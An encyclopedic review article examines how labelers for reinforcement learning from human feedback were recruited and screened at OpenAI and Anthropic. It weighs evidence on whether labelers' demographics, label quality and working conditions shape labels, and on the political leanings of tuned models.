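# Unrepresentative Evaluator Selection in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

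## The problem as stated in 2023, and who the labelers were

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, which first learn to predict how text continues by training on vast amounts of it. A model with only this first training, called a base model, reproduces the abuse and errors in that text. RLHF makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. Those people are labelers (also called evaluators, annotators or crowdworkers), mostly contractors whom a company finds through online work platforms and pays to compare the model's answers. In the two early systems with the fullest public record, a few dozen labelers did most of the labeling. Far more people use the resulting models, and critics have asked whether the labelers resemble those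 users and how much it matters if they don't.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps, and the standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first had labelers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They then used pairs of answers from those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the score and σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a labeler would pick y₁. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty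 for changing too much from the starting model.

The reward model replaces the labelers in that last step, which used about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT. It carries over any patterns it learned from their choices, including unintended ones. The formula also has no term for who made a choice, so training treats disagreement between labelers about the same pair as noise.

### The argument of Casper and colleagues

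In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) begin their list of the method's problems with the people who give the feedback. They write that OpenAI selected labelers for agreement with its researchers, which "suggests a clear selection effect" in the data. The labelers at OpenAI and Anthropic were also not representative of the general population. About half of OpenAI's were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. Anthropic's were 68% white, hired from an initial population that was 82% white. Such a pool can introduce implicit biases that are hard to predict and that models then amplify during training. The instructions that developers write for labelers add a second layer of arbitrary choice, whose effects nobody had publicly studied.

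Readers can check the claims about screening and demographics against the companies' own papers. The claim about amplification is causal, and Casper and colleagues support it by citing two earlier papers by Peng and colleagues, without measuring anything on an RLHF model themselves. They also cite findings, by Santurkar and colleagues among others, that models became more politically biased after RLHF, but they add that the exact cause remains unclear.

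Casper and colleagues also class each problem on their list as tractable or fundamental. A tractable problem is one that developers could reasonably solve within RLHF by improving their methodology. A fundamental problem is serious enough that overcoming it would take a method that no longer counts as RLHF. They class the selection of labelers as tractable, which by their definition means that better recruiting, screening and training could deal with it. But elsewhere in the survey they say the best way to select and train labelers remains unclear, so calling the problem tractable reflects an expectation more than a known solution.

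Casper and colleagues classify a related problem as fundamental rather than tractable, namely that "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." In three studies they cite, labelers agreed with one another or with researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, and a single reward model trained on such differing judgments favors the majority. A company could therefore recruit a perfectly representative group of labelers and still train its model on the majority's preferences. Casper and colleagues describe the line between their two categories as soft, and it is especially soft here, because the value of a representative group depends on which views remain after the developer combines its judgments.

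### OpenAI's labelers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They kept the team small on purpose, so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. Candidates went through a screening process with four criteria:

1. They flagged sensitive passages (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on), and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
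2. They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. They wrote replies to a small set of delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. Beyond these cutoffs, the researchers chose labelers subjectively.

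Casper and colleagues read this record correctly and could have put the point more strongly, since three of the four criteria measured candidates against the researchers' own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues used the fourth, a self-assessment, because they wanted a team that could collectively recognise offence to many kinds of people and, they explain, could not hire contractors on demographic criteria for legal reasons. A company that reads the law this way can't recruit to demographic quotas, which limits what "better selection" could mean in practice.

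It is harder to tell how far the screening skewed the data. The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not visibly narrow the range of opinion. It could still have moved the whole pool towards the researchers' views, since agreement rates among labelers would not show such a shift.

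Casper and colleagues' figure of "roughly 50%" Filipino and Bangladeshi labelers rests on a small survey. OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire, and 19 people answered. Of these, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and seven other nationalities had 5% each. Those percentages fit 18 answers to the question, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven people of seven other nationalities. The Filipino and Bangladeshi share is thus 44%, or eight people. In a team of 40, the share could have been anywhere from 20%, if no other labeler came from those two countries, to 75%, if all the others did. The broader point, that the labelers were unrepresentative, doesn't depend on the exact figure. Ouyang and colleagues call the group "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" their models would affect,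 and say the labelers primarily spoke English and worked on almost entirely English instructions.

InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes offering several possible answers to a simple question that had one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which the reward model then picked up. They didn't test this explanation. They also had labelers prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when grading the final models.

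### The test on held-out labelers

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI checked in two ways whether their models had merely learned the tastes of particular labelers. First, they split the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Second, the unscreened labelers judged the finished models, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, its base model, about as often as the training labelers did.

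This is good evidence against overfitting to a few individuals, but it is almost no evidence about the public. Everyone in the five-way split had passed the same screen, and the test measures only whether preferences in one part of the pool predict those in another. A pool whose members all shared an unusual taste would pass easily, because the gap shrinks as the pool becomes more uniform.

The unscreened labelers are a somewhat better sample, but they too came through Upwork and Scale AI. They were also comparing a model trained to follow instructions with one that often failed to, and people of most backgrounds would probably make the same choice. Differences in background had little room to appear, because only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgment, by the contractors' own tagging. An average over thousands of requests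 for stories, summaries and lists of ideas can hide sharp disagreement on the few contested ones. Ouyang and colleagues also leave this open, and call for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree.

### Anthropic's labelers

Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let labelers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Its researchers began with US-based workers who held the "Master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed their conversations with the model and kept working with those who wrote in a sophisticated and varied way. Further hires from Upwork brought the regular group to around 30.

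Nobody in that group had to agree with the researchers. The team later measured agreement at about 63% on choices between two answers, where random guessing would give 50%.

Bai and colleagues still selected their labelers, even without the agreement test. They chose people for their writing, on the conjecture that those who write well also judge answers well, so the selection depended on the researchers' own taste in writing. They also tried to assess labelers by their performance in reviewing one another's conversations, but the results matched the researchers' spot-checks poorly. They limited the work to people in the United States, which excluded most of the world, because international workers' data had looked worse in spot-checks, though they had not studied the difference systematically.

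Pay also affected whose judgments were used to train the reward model. About half of the regular workers came from each platform, but those on MTurk were paid per task and opted in to more work, and they usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. This means that about fifteen people made roughly four fifths of the regular group's choices. A demographic survey counts each person once, but the reward model is trained on comparisons, so the published percentages don't show how much each kind of person contributed.

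Casper and colleagues also didn't read the survey carefully enough. Their 68% white figure is 19 of 28 regular workers, and their "initial evaluator population" is 115 other MTurk workers, of whom 94 were white. Those 115 were a second workforce that mainly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke the model into harmful answers. They were not a pool of applicants from which Anthropic picked its regulars, many of whom came from Upwork. The two figures therefore don't describe a hiring process that began at 82% white and ended at 68%.

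The table sets the answers to Anthropic's survey beside those to OpenAI's.

| | InstructGPT labelers, Ouyang and colleagues | Regular workers, Bai and colleagues | Other MTurk workers, Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Female | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |

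The three groups differ from each other about as much as any of them differs from a plausible general population. The regular workers at both companies included hardly anyone over 55, and all three groups had many graduates, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's pools lean in opposite directions on ethnicity and nationality. Casper and colleagues never say which "general population" they mean. A pool that is 68% white is fairly close to the population of the United States but very far from that of the world. Their claim that labelers differ from the public is right for nearly any choice of population, but the size and even the direction of the difference depend on that choice, and estimates of it rest on a few dozen survey forms.

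### What a pool should represent

Neither company fully answered the question of what labelers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles, each of which calls for a different pool of labelers.

Labelers may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' views to the many cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers may then overrule them whenever they get one wrong. Labelers may instead supply evidence, either about a fact (such as whether a dosage is correct) or about what a community believes (such as whether it finds a phrase offensive). Designers who ignore good evidence make a mistake, so on this view they have a reason to defer to labelers even when they disagree. Or labelers may hold a kind of authority, as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer because of who its members are. Coyne argues that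 they would then have to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer would have to consent to their having a say. Neither 2022 pool comes close to meeting these conditions.

On the extension view, a sensible designer would screen labelers for agreement with researchers, and Coyne calls concerns about representation in such cases "simply misplaced". Coyne counts InstructGPT as one of these cases, quoting Ouyang and colleagues' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. If that is right, the selection effect that Casper and colleagues found is an intended result of the pipeline.

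This classification is a little too neat. In the same discussion, Ouyang and colleagues say they were also aligning the model to their labelers' preferences and, through the prompts, to those of OpenAI's customers, and they decline to claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Coyne also notices the mixture. Asking candidates which cultural groups they can speak for makes sense if labelers are there to supply evidence about those groups, but much less sense if they are there to copy the researchers. Coyne reads Anthropic's project as an evidence model, but its researchers discussed hard cases with labelers over Slack and so mixed their own views into the evidence.

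The instructions suffer from the same confusion. OpenAI's labelers had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear by whose standard. Coyne thinks a labeler could reasonably have applied company policy, personal conviction or a guess at community norms, and conjectures that this may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. Coyne lists the effect of instructions on labelers among the questions that still need empirical work, three years after Casper and colleagues complained that nobody had studied it.

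Coyne also distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains many relevant kinds of people, from a representative one, which contains them in roughly the same proportions as the population. A developer who wants to know what a community thinks would normally want a representative pool. Variety matters more for finding out how an answer might do harm, because people in a given situation often see harms that outsiders miss, and a group too small to be included in a proportional pool may know something that nobody else does. For factual accuracy, the developer wants expertise and may leave out people who lack it.

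Coyne therefore advises developers to split labeling into separate tasks and choose a pool for each. The designers' own taste can settle matters of style, while community standards should settle offensiveness. On political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance or refuse to answer, Coyne would give a representative body a binding say. These distinctions make the complaint of Casper and colleagues more precise. An unrepresentative pool is a defect where the right answer depends on what the public thinks or on who has the standing to decide, but it does no obvious harm when it ranks two summaries of a news article.

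One objection is that a company could escape all criticism by declaring its labelers an extension of itself. Coyne grants developers some claim to do this, since they own the product and their reputation depends on it, and the arrangement at least keeps responsibility for harm in one place. But it also lets an arbitrary few make decisions that affect many people. Coyne also warns against a company advertising its labelers' independent judgment while holding them to its own, because responsibility then appears to move to people who never had control.

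### What developers disclose

To tell which of these roles a company's labelers play, an outsider has to know how the company chose and instructed them. Casper and colleagues proposed a list of things that companies should disclose when they use RLHF for high-stakes systems, to the public or at least to auditors. Several items concern labelers:

- how the company selected and trained them, as a check on whether they are "malicious, unrepresentative, or incapable";
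- what type of feedback they gave, and on which examples;
- what quality control the company applied, and how consistent the labelers were with one another;
- how the reward model handled their disagreements.

The list has no separate entry for demographics or for the text of the instructions, although Casper and colleagues had raised both as problems.

The two papers from 2022 do well by this standard. Both describe recruitment, selection, agreement rates and a demographic survey, and both reproduce part of their instructions to labelers. Critics can criticize the labeler pools in such detail because the papers disclose this information.

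Later documentation looks thinner. In 2026 Coyne found that technical reports often leave the reasons for these choices "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". The developers' pipelines that Coyne could classify by their treatment of labelers were described in papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published between 2019 and 2022. Four papers from 2023 and 2024 fitted any of the three roles equally well, largely because their authors took the preference data for granted. Coyne surveyed landmark research rather than every company's documentation, so some developers may disclose more than this suggests. Still, Coyne went back to 2022 for a detailed account of whom a leading developer had hired to judge its model. To that extent, claims about the labelers behind current systems are extrapolations from a few dozen people in that year.

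## How a labeler's background and working conditions change the labels

The make-up of a labeler pool matters only if different people would give different labels. Most research on this is about ratings of offensive or unsafe text rather than the choices between two answers that RLHF uses, so the evidence is somewhat indirect.

### Differences between groups

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American MTurk workers to rate 15 short posts and found that the workers' beliefs predicted their ratings better than race or gender did. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. For the anti-Black posts, participants' scores on a scale of racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.51 with their average offensiveness ratings, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation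 between participants. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. This difference of 0.30 standard deviations accounts for about 1% of the variation.

Participants who were more conservative or scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less toxic and the posts in African American English as more toxic. A pool of such labelers would therefore be too lenient on anti-Black text and too strict on text in African American English, by other people's standards.

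Sap and colleagues picked those 15 posts by hand to bring out such contrasts. They also ran a more realistic study, in which 173 participants rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Participants with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the study found no statistically significant association with race, gender or political leaning.

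The most detailed data for chatbots come from *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023). They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and kept 104 after quality checks. Each labeler rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups on a single conversation. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the labeler answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

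About a hundred ratings make such comparisons possible. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black labelers called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white labelers. They chose this example because it shows a gap. When they modeled all 350 conversations together with 990 others, rated by 252 people in the United States and India, ratings did not clearly vary by race alone. Combinations of traits mattered more. By their estimate, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe. They also report a strong effect of age, but the finding is hard to use because their text and a figure caption give opposite directions for it.

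The broadest recent comparison is by Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Out of 1,062 candidate records they found only eight safety datasets that reported both the labelers' demographics and where they came from. For each dataset they first fitted a model without any of this information:

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

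Here H_ij is the rating that person i gave item j, β₀ is the overall average, u_i is how strict that person is, v_j is how severe the item is, and ε_ij is whatever remains. The researchers then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model, and measured how much of the variation in u_i these explained. Demographics significantly improved the model in six of the eight datasets, but on average they explained only 5.25% of the variation in strictness. The labeler's cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, explained about as much (5.08%).

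These percentages are small partly because the model measures each labeler's overall strictness. A group that is stricter than others about religion but more relaxed about swearing has an average u_i near zero, even if it disagrees strongly with others on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also counted items that a majority in exactly one of four broad cultural groups would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five labelers from more traditional countries found the comment offensive, while none of the eight from secular countries did.

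The 10% figure is rough. It counts items where the probability of such a split is above 0.5, and it falls to about 3% if the cutoff is 0.7. A cultural group needed only three ratings on an item to be included, and groups that small will sometimes split by chance. Running the same count on randomly shuffled groups would show how often this happens.

### Predicting an individual's labels

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found that knowing a labeler's group did not help to predict that labeler's ratings, although it should if groups differ. (The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how an individual behaves from the average of a group.) They trained models on toxicity ratings by 5,002 people to predict each person's ratings. One version had a component for each individual, and another added components for groups defined by gender,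 age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components as the second, but with people shuffled between the groups at random. The version with real groups predicted ratings no better than the one with shuffled groups. For men, for example, the accuracy score was 67.7 with real groups, 67.6 with shuffled groups and 68.0 with no groups.

This was a hard test of whether demographics help, though, because every model had already learned from the same person's ratings of other comments, and group membership could help only by adding information those ratings lacked. A company hiring a new labeler doesn't have that person's earlier ratings.

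Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) come closer to the employer's position in their follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets with 2,614 labelers in all, including the 350 conversations of Aroyo and colleagues, and tested it on people who weren't in the training data. Adding a person's age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved the model's predictions. These traits did help for people who were in the training data, but mainly when nobody else shared the same combination, so the model was using the traits to identify individuals.

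This is fairly strong evidence that four standard traits do little to predict a new labeler's labels. The traits could still help slightly, since a dataset with 104 labelers may be too small for a model to learn a weak pattern. All the labelers were in the United States, so the dataset leaves out the cultural differences that Saakyan and colleagues studied. Orlikowski and colleagues also point to a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic traits improved predictions and individual identifiers made them worse.

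Two further studies found little difference even between group averages. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 people judged which of two actions was better in about 2,260 everyday dilemmas. The share choosing the more empathetic action was 42% among both English and American participants, and between 41% and 47% in every age group. But these figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences on individual dilemmas can cancel out, and nearly all the participants came from two similar countries.

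*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) is closer to RLHF, because its participants chose between two answers, one modified to reduce harm. They preferred the modified answer 66.8% of the time, and location, language and experience had no statistically significant effect. However, the estimated effects were not small. People working outside the United States were 20% less likely to choose the modified answer, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that background makes no difference.

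### What this means for demographic quotas

Group averages can differ reliably even when group membership is a poor predictor of individual ratings. In the figures from Sap and colleagues, Black participants rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than white participants did by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, a difference that shows up clearly with hundreds of participants. But if ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black participant would rate the posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

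Based on the same figures, a quota would probably hardly change the average label in a small pool. Suppose a company's labelers are all white and number 40, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT. If the company changed the pool so that 13% were Black, the expected average rating of the anti-Black posts would rise by about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Individuals differ much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.86 points, so chance alone would typically put the average of 40 people about 0.14 points from that of the population they came from. Hiring more people would matter more for average strictness than matching proportions.

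The effect is larger on a contested item, but proportional quotas may still not change the label. Based on the percentages from Homan and colleagues, about 40% of a pool that is 13% Black and otherwise white would call the lynching conversation unsafe, so a majority vote would not mark it unsafe. In an evenly divided pool, about 53% would call it unsafe, and the label would flip. This supports Coyne's distinction between diverse and representative pools. A developer looking for harms that a minority notices has to recruit more of that minority than its share of the population, or stop deciding labels by majority vote.

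Quotas are feasible, at least for researchers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to evaluate chatbots, stratified by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Including political affiliation is sensible because beliefs predicted ratings much better than race did. Saakyan and colleagues likewise cite research in which people's moral values predicted safety ratings better than demographics, but note that data on values is expensive to collect. They also warn that crowdworkers with several nationalities may report whichever one pays the most, so a pool may appear to meet its quotas when it doesn't.

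### Quality and representativeness

A perfectly representative pool of labelers can still produce bad labels, because a label may not record a judgment that the labeler actually holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF research has neglected this problem. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot.

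Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by finding cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used two datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' replies in their own conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 and a reworded version 0.

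The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because in four of the seven prompt pairs behind it, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap between their scores could be correct. In the other three pairs, where both prompts had the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. That is still a lot of instability for data that developers might use to decide what a model should refuse.

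In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers also gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues cleaned the data by removing the most inconsistent labelers, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

It is less clear that the new labels are better. Consistency and strictness may be linked partly because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Aroyo and colleagues treated such uniform scoring as a sign of poor work and removed people who gave every conversation the same label. A consistency check could therefore favor labelers whom their check would remove. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

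A developer who wants both good labels and a representative pool therefore has a problem, because a quality filter also changes whose labels are counted. In PluriHarms, demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the evidence suggests that filtering there removes people who are more permissive rather than particular groups. In the Aroyo and colleagues data, however, counts before and after filtering show that the filter removed 14 of 61 men but 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black labelers but none of the 22 Latine labelers. These numbers are small and the differences could be partly chance, but filtering left a pool that researchers had carefully balanced less balanced.

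Some filters directly penalize labelers for disagreeing with others. Homan and colleagues flagged labelers who disagreed unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before excluding anyone. The inspection matters because a careful labeler with a rare point of view can look as much like an outlier as a careless one. InstructGPT faced the same problem before labeling began, because it screened labelers for agreement with researchers. Checking whether each labeler's own answers are consistent avoids this problem, but PluriHarms shows that it can still shift the result.

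### Working conditions

Working conditions can also lead to poor labels. Labelers who are paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour by working faster, and at Anthropic in 2022, workers paid this way supplied most of the regular group's comparisons. Aroyo and colleagues checked for rushing by measuring how often each labeler finished in less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time. This measure can identify labelers who rush, but it doesn't show that their pay is the reason. Researchers could test that by giving the same comparisons to two similar groups and paying one by the task and the other by the hour.

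Unclear instructions cause a different kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If each applies their own reading consistently, checks based on repeated ratings won't find the problem, and the developer may mistake the effect of a badly worded question for a disagreement about values. Time pressure makes this problem worse by encouraging snap judgments, though Ghafouri and colleagues base this claim on earlier behavioral research and don't measure the effect themselves.

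Distressing material may also shift what labelers prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe two ways this could happen. Labelers may carry strain from reviewing harmful content into comparing ordinary answers, if the same contractor gives them both jobs, or the comparisons themselves may contain upsetting material. They write the probability that a labeler in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ as σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)), the usual reward-model formula with a score that depends on the labeler's state. The reward model learns the average of this probability over the states labelers were in. If good and bad days balance out, the effect is ordinary noise that more data will reduce. But if most of the workforce is under strain for months, the average shifts, and more labels from the same people won't correct it.

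The claim that harsh working conditions change labels is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not measure any effect on labels, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less from preference comparisons. Datasets available to outsiders usually lack the information needed for a test, such as what a labeler had seen earlier, how long they had been working and whether they had taken breaks. Evidence of an effect on labels is needed to support the claim that harsh conditions distort models, though it is reasonable to object to those conditions for the workers' sake without it.

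Labelers also have an incentive to hand the work to a chatbot, especially when they are paid by the task. The label then records the chatbot's preference, whatever the labeler's background. This could make the labels less varied. On dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that repeated answers from a single model agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. Those models were giving advice, not labeling, so the comparison is indirect. But if labelers relied on chatbots in the same way, they would agree more often, and a developer could easily mistake this for better labeling.

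Developers have been moving from general crowdworkers towards highly paid experts. This may improve the labels on technical questions, but it also changes the pool of labelers again, which can shift the labels. In the data from Aroyo and colleagues, in-house safety experts labeled the same 350 conversations as the crowd and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts also wrote the company's rating guidelines, so their labels partly reflect company policy. Doctors or programmers hired from outside might differ from the crowd in other ways.

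## Whether the choice of labelers changes the trained model

Differences between labelers matter to users only if they change the trained model's answers. The best-known evidence that they do comes from comparing models with opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the developers had tuned the other five on human feedback. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65, and called the resulting dataset OpinionQA.

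### Comparing models with opinion polls

For each question q, Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer, leaving out refusals. This gave them a distribution D_m(q) to compare with the distribution D_G(q) of a group's answers. Their alignment score is an average over all the questions:

A = average over q of [1 − WD(D_m(q), D_G(q)) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share of the answers one place along the scale adds that share to the total, and moving it two places adds twice as much. The distance can't exceed N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

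Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered answers and a model always picks the first. Matching the model means moving 30% of people by one place, 20% by two and 10% by three, so WD = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0 and the score is 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67. A model that picked at random would score 0.83. The score penalizes a model for always giving the most popular answer and can be high for one that answers at random.

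The table gives some of the scores that Santurkar and colleagues found.

| Group | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

Text-davinci-003 agreed less than davinci with both ends of the political spectrum. Its score was 0.111 lower with very conservative people and 0.057 lower with very liberal people. People often summarize this result by saying that human feedback made models more liberal, but that is true only in the sense that agreement with liberals fell less. The larger change was that the model's answers became less varied. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, including approval of Joe Biden, while real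 Democrats and Republicans disagree among themselves. It also agreed more with conservatives on some topics, such as religion.

Narrowing can create a political gap even if the model still favors the same answer. For example, if 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives say yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that says yes 55% of the time scores 0.85 with liberals and 0.75 with conservatives. If training pushes it to say yes every time, both scores fall, as they do in the table, to 0.70 and 0.30, and the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.40. This may explain some of the shift in text-davinci-003.

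The study also can't show that labelers caused the shift, because it didn't vary the labelers. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models agreed most with liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious people, and that this fitted the young graduates in the InstructGPT survey. They cautioned that they could not conclude the models' views were the labelers' own, because OpenAI had not published who labeled for its commercial models. The match is also loose, since OpenAI's survey asked about age and education but not about politics, income or religion. Santurkar and colleagues connected the models' poor fit with people over 65 to the lack of older labelers, but the base models, which had no labelers, also fitted older people poorly.

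Casper and colleagues also cite the study for a claim about ChatGPT, which was not among the nine models. The tuned group mixes models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained only to imitate approved examples (supervised learning). OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so some of the difference between them may predate any feedback. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base model, which suggests that human feedback doesn't always change opinions much.

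Finally, the multiple-choice format may bring out opinions that users would rarely see. Developers discourage tuned models from taking sides on contentious issues, yet these models refused to answer as little as 1–2% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the same leanings appear in ordinary conversation.

### Other explanations for the political skew

Later research also finds that tuned models lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies and concludes that most leading models do so, mildly or strongly, especially on polarized topics. The cause is much less clear, and several explanations don't involve the choice of labelers.

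One is the text that models learn from before any feedback. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a ratio of between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining data. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated at 0.88 with the models' positions, and the link was already there in most of the base models. Base models haven't been trained on labelers' feedback, so labelers can't explain a lean in them. However, eight issues is a small number, and a correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the positions.

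The left-leaning skew was stronger in the data for later training. In OLMo 3's preference data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 4.5 to 1, although few documents were political. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a consistent finding by Faulborn and colleagues (2025) that base models are often fairly neutral and tuned models lean further left. Pretraining could give models a weak lean that later training strengthens.

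On international politics, later training seems to create leanings as well as strengthen existing ones. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions by asking them which side had acted more justifiably in invented disputes between two countries. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral about China, while the tuned version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved answers in the direction expected from the developer's home country. If the direction were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight, but a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.03).

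Bladon and Bent compared models before and after all of the later training but, despite their title, did not study the humans involved. That training can include examples written by staff, text from other models and company rules on sensitive subjects, as well as labelers' choices. A rule about how to discuss China could produce the Qwen result with any group of labelers. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have leanings that their multiple-choice questions do not reveal.

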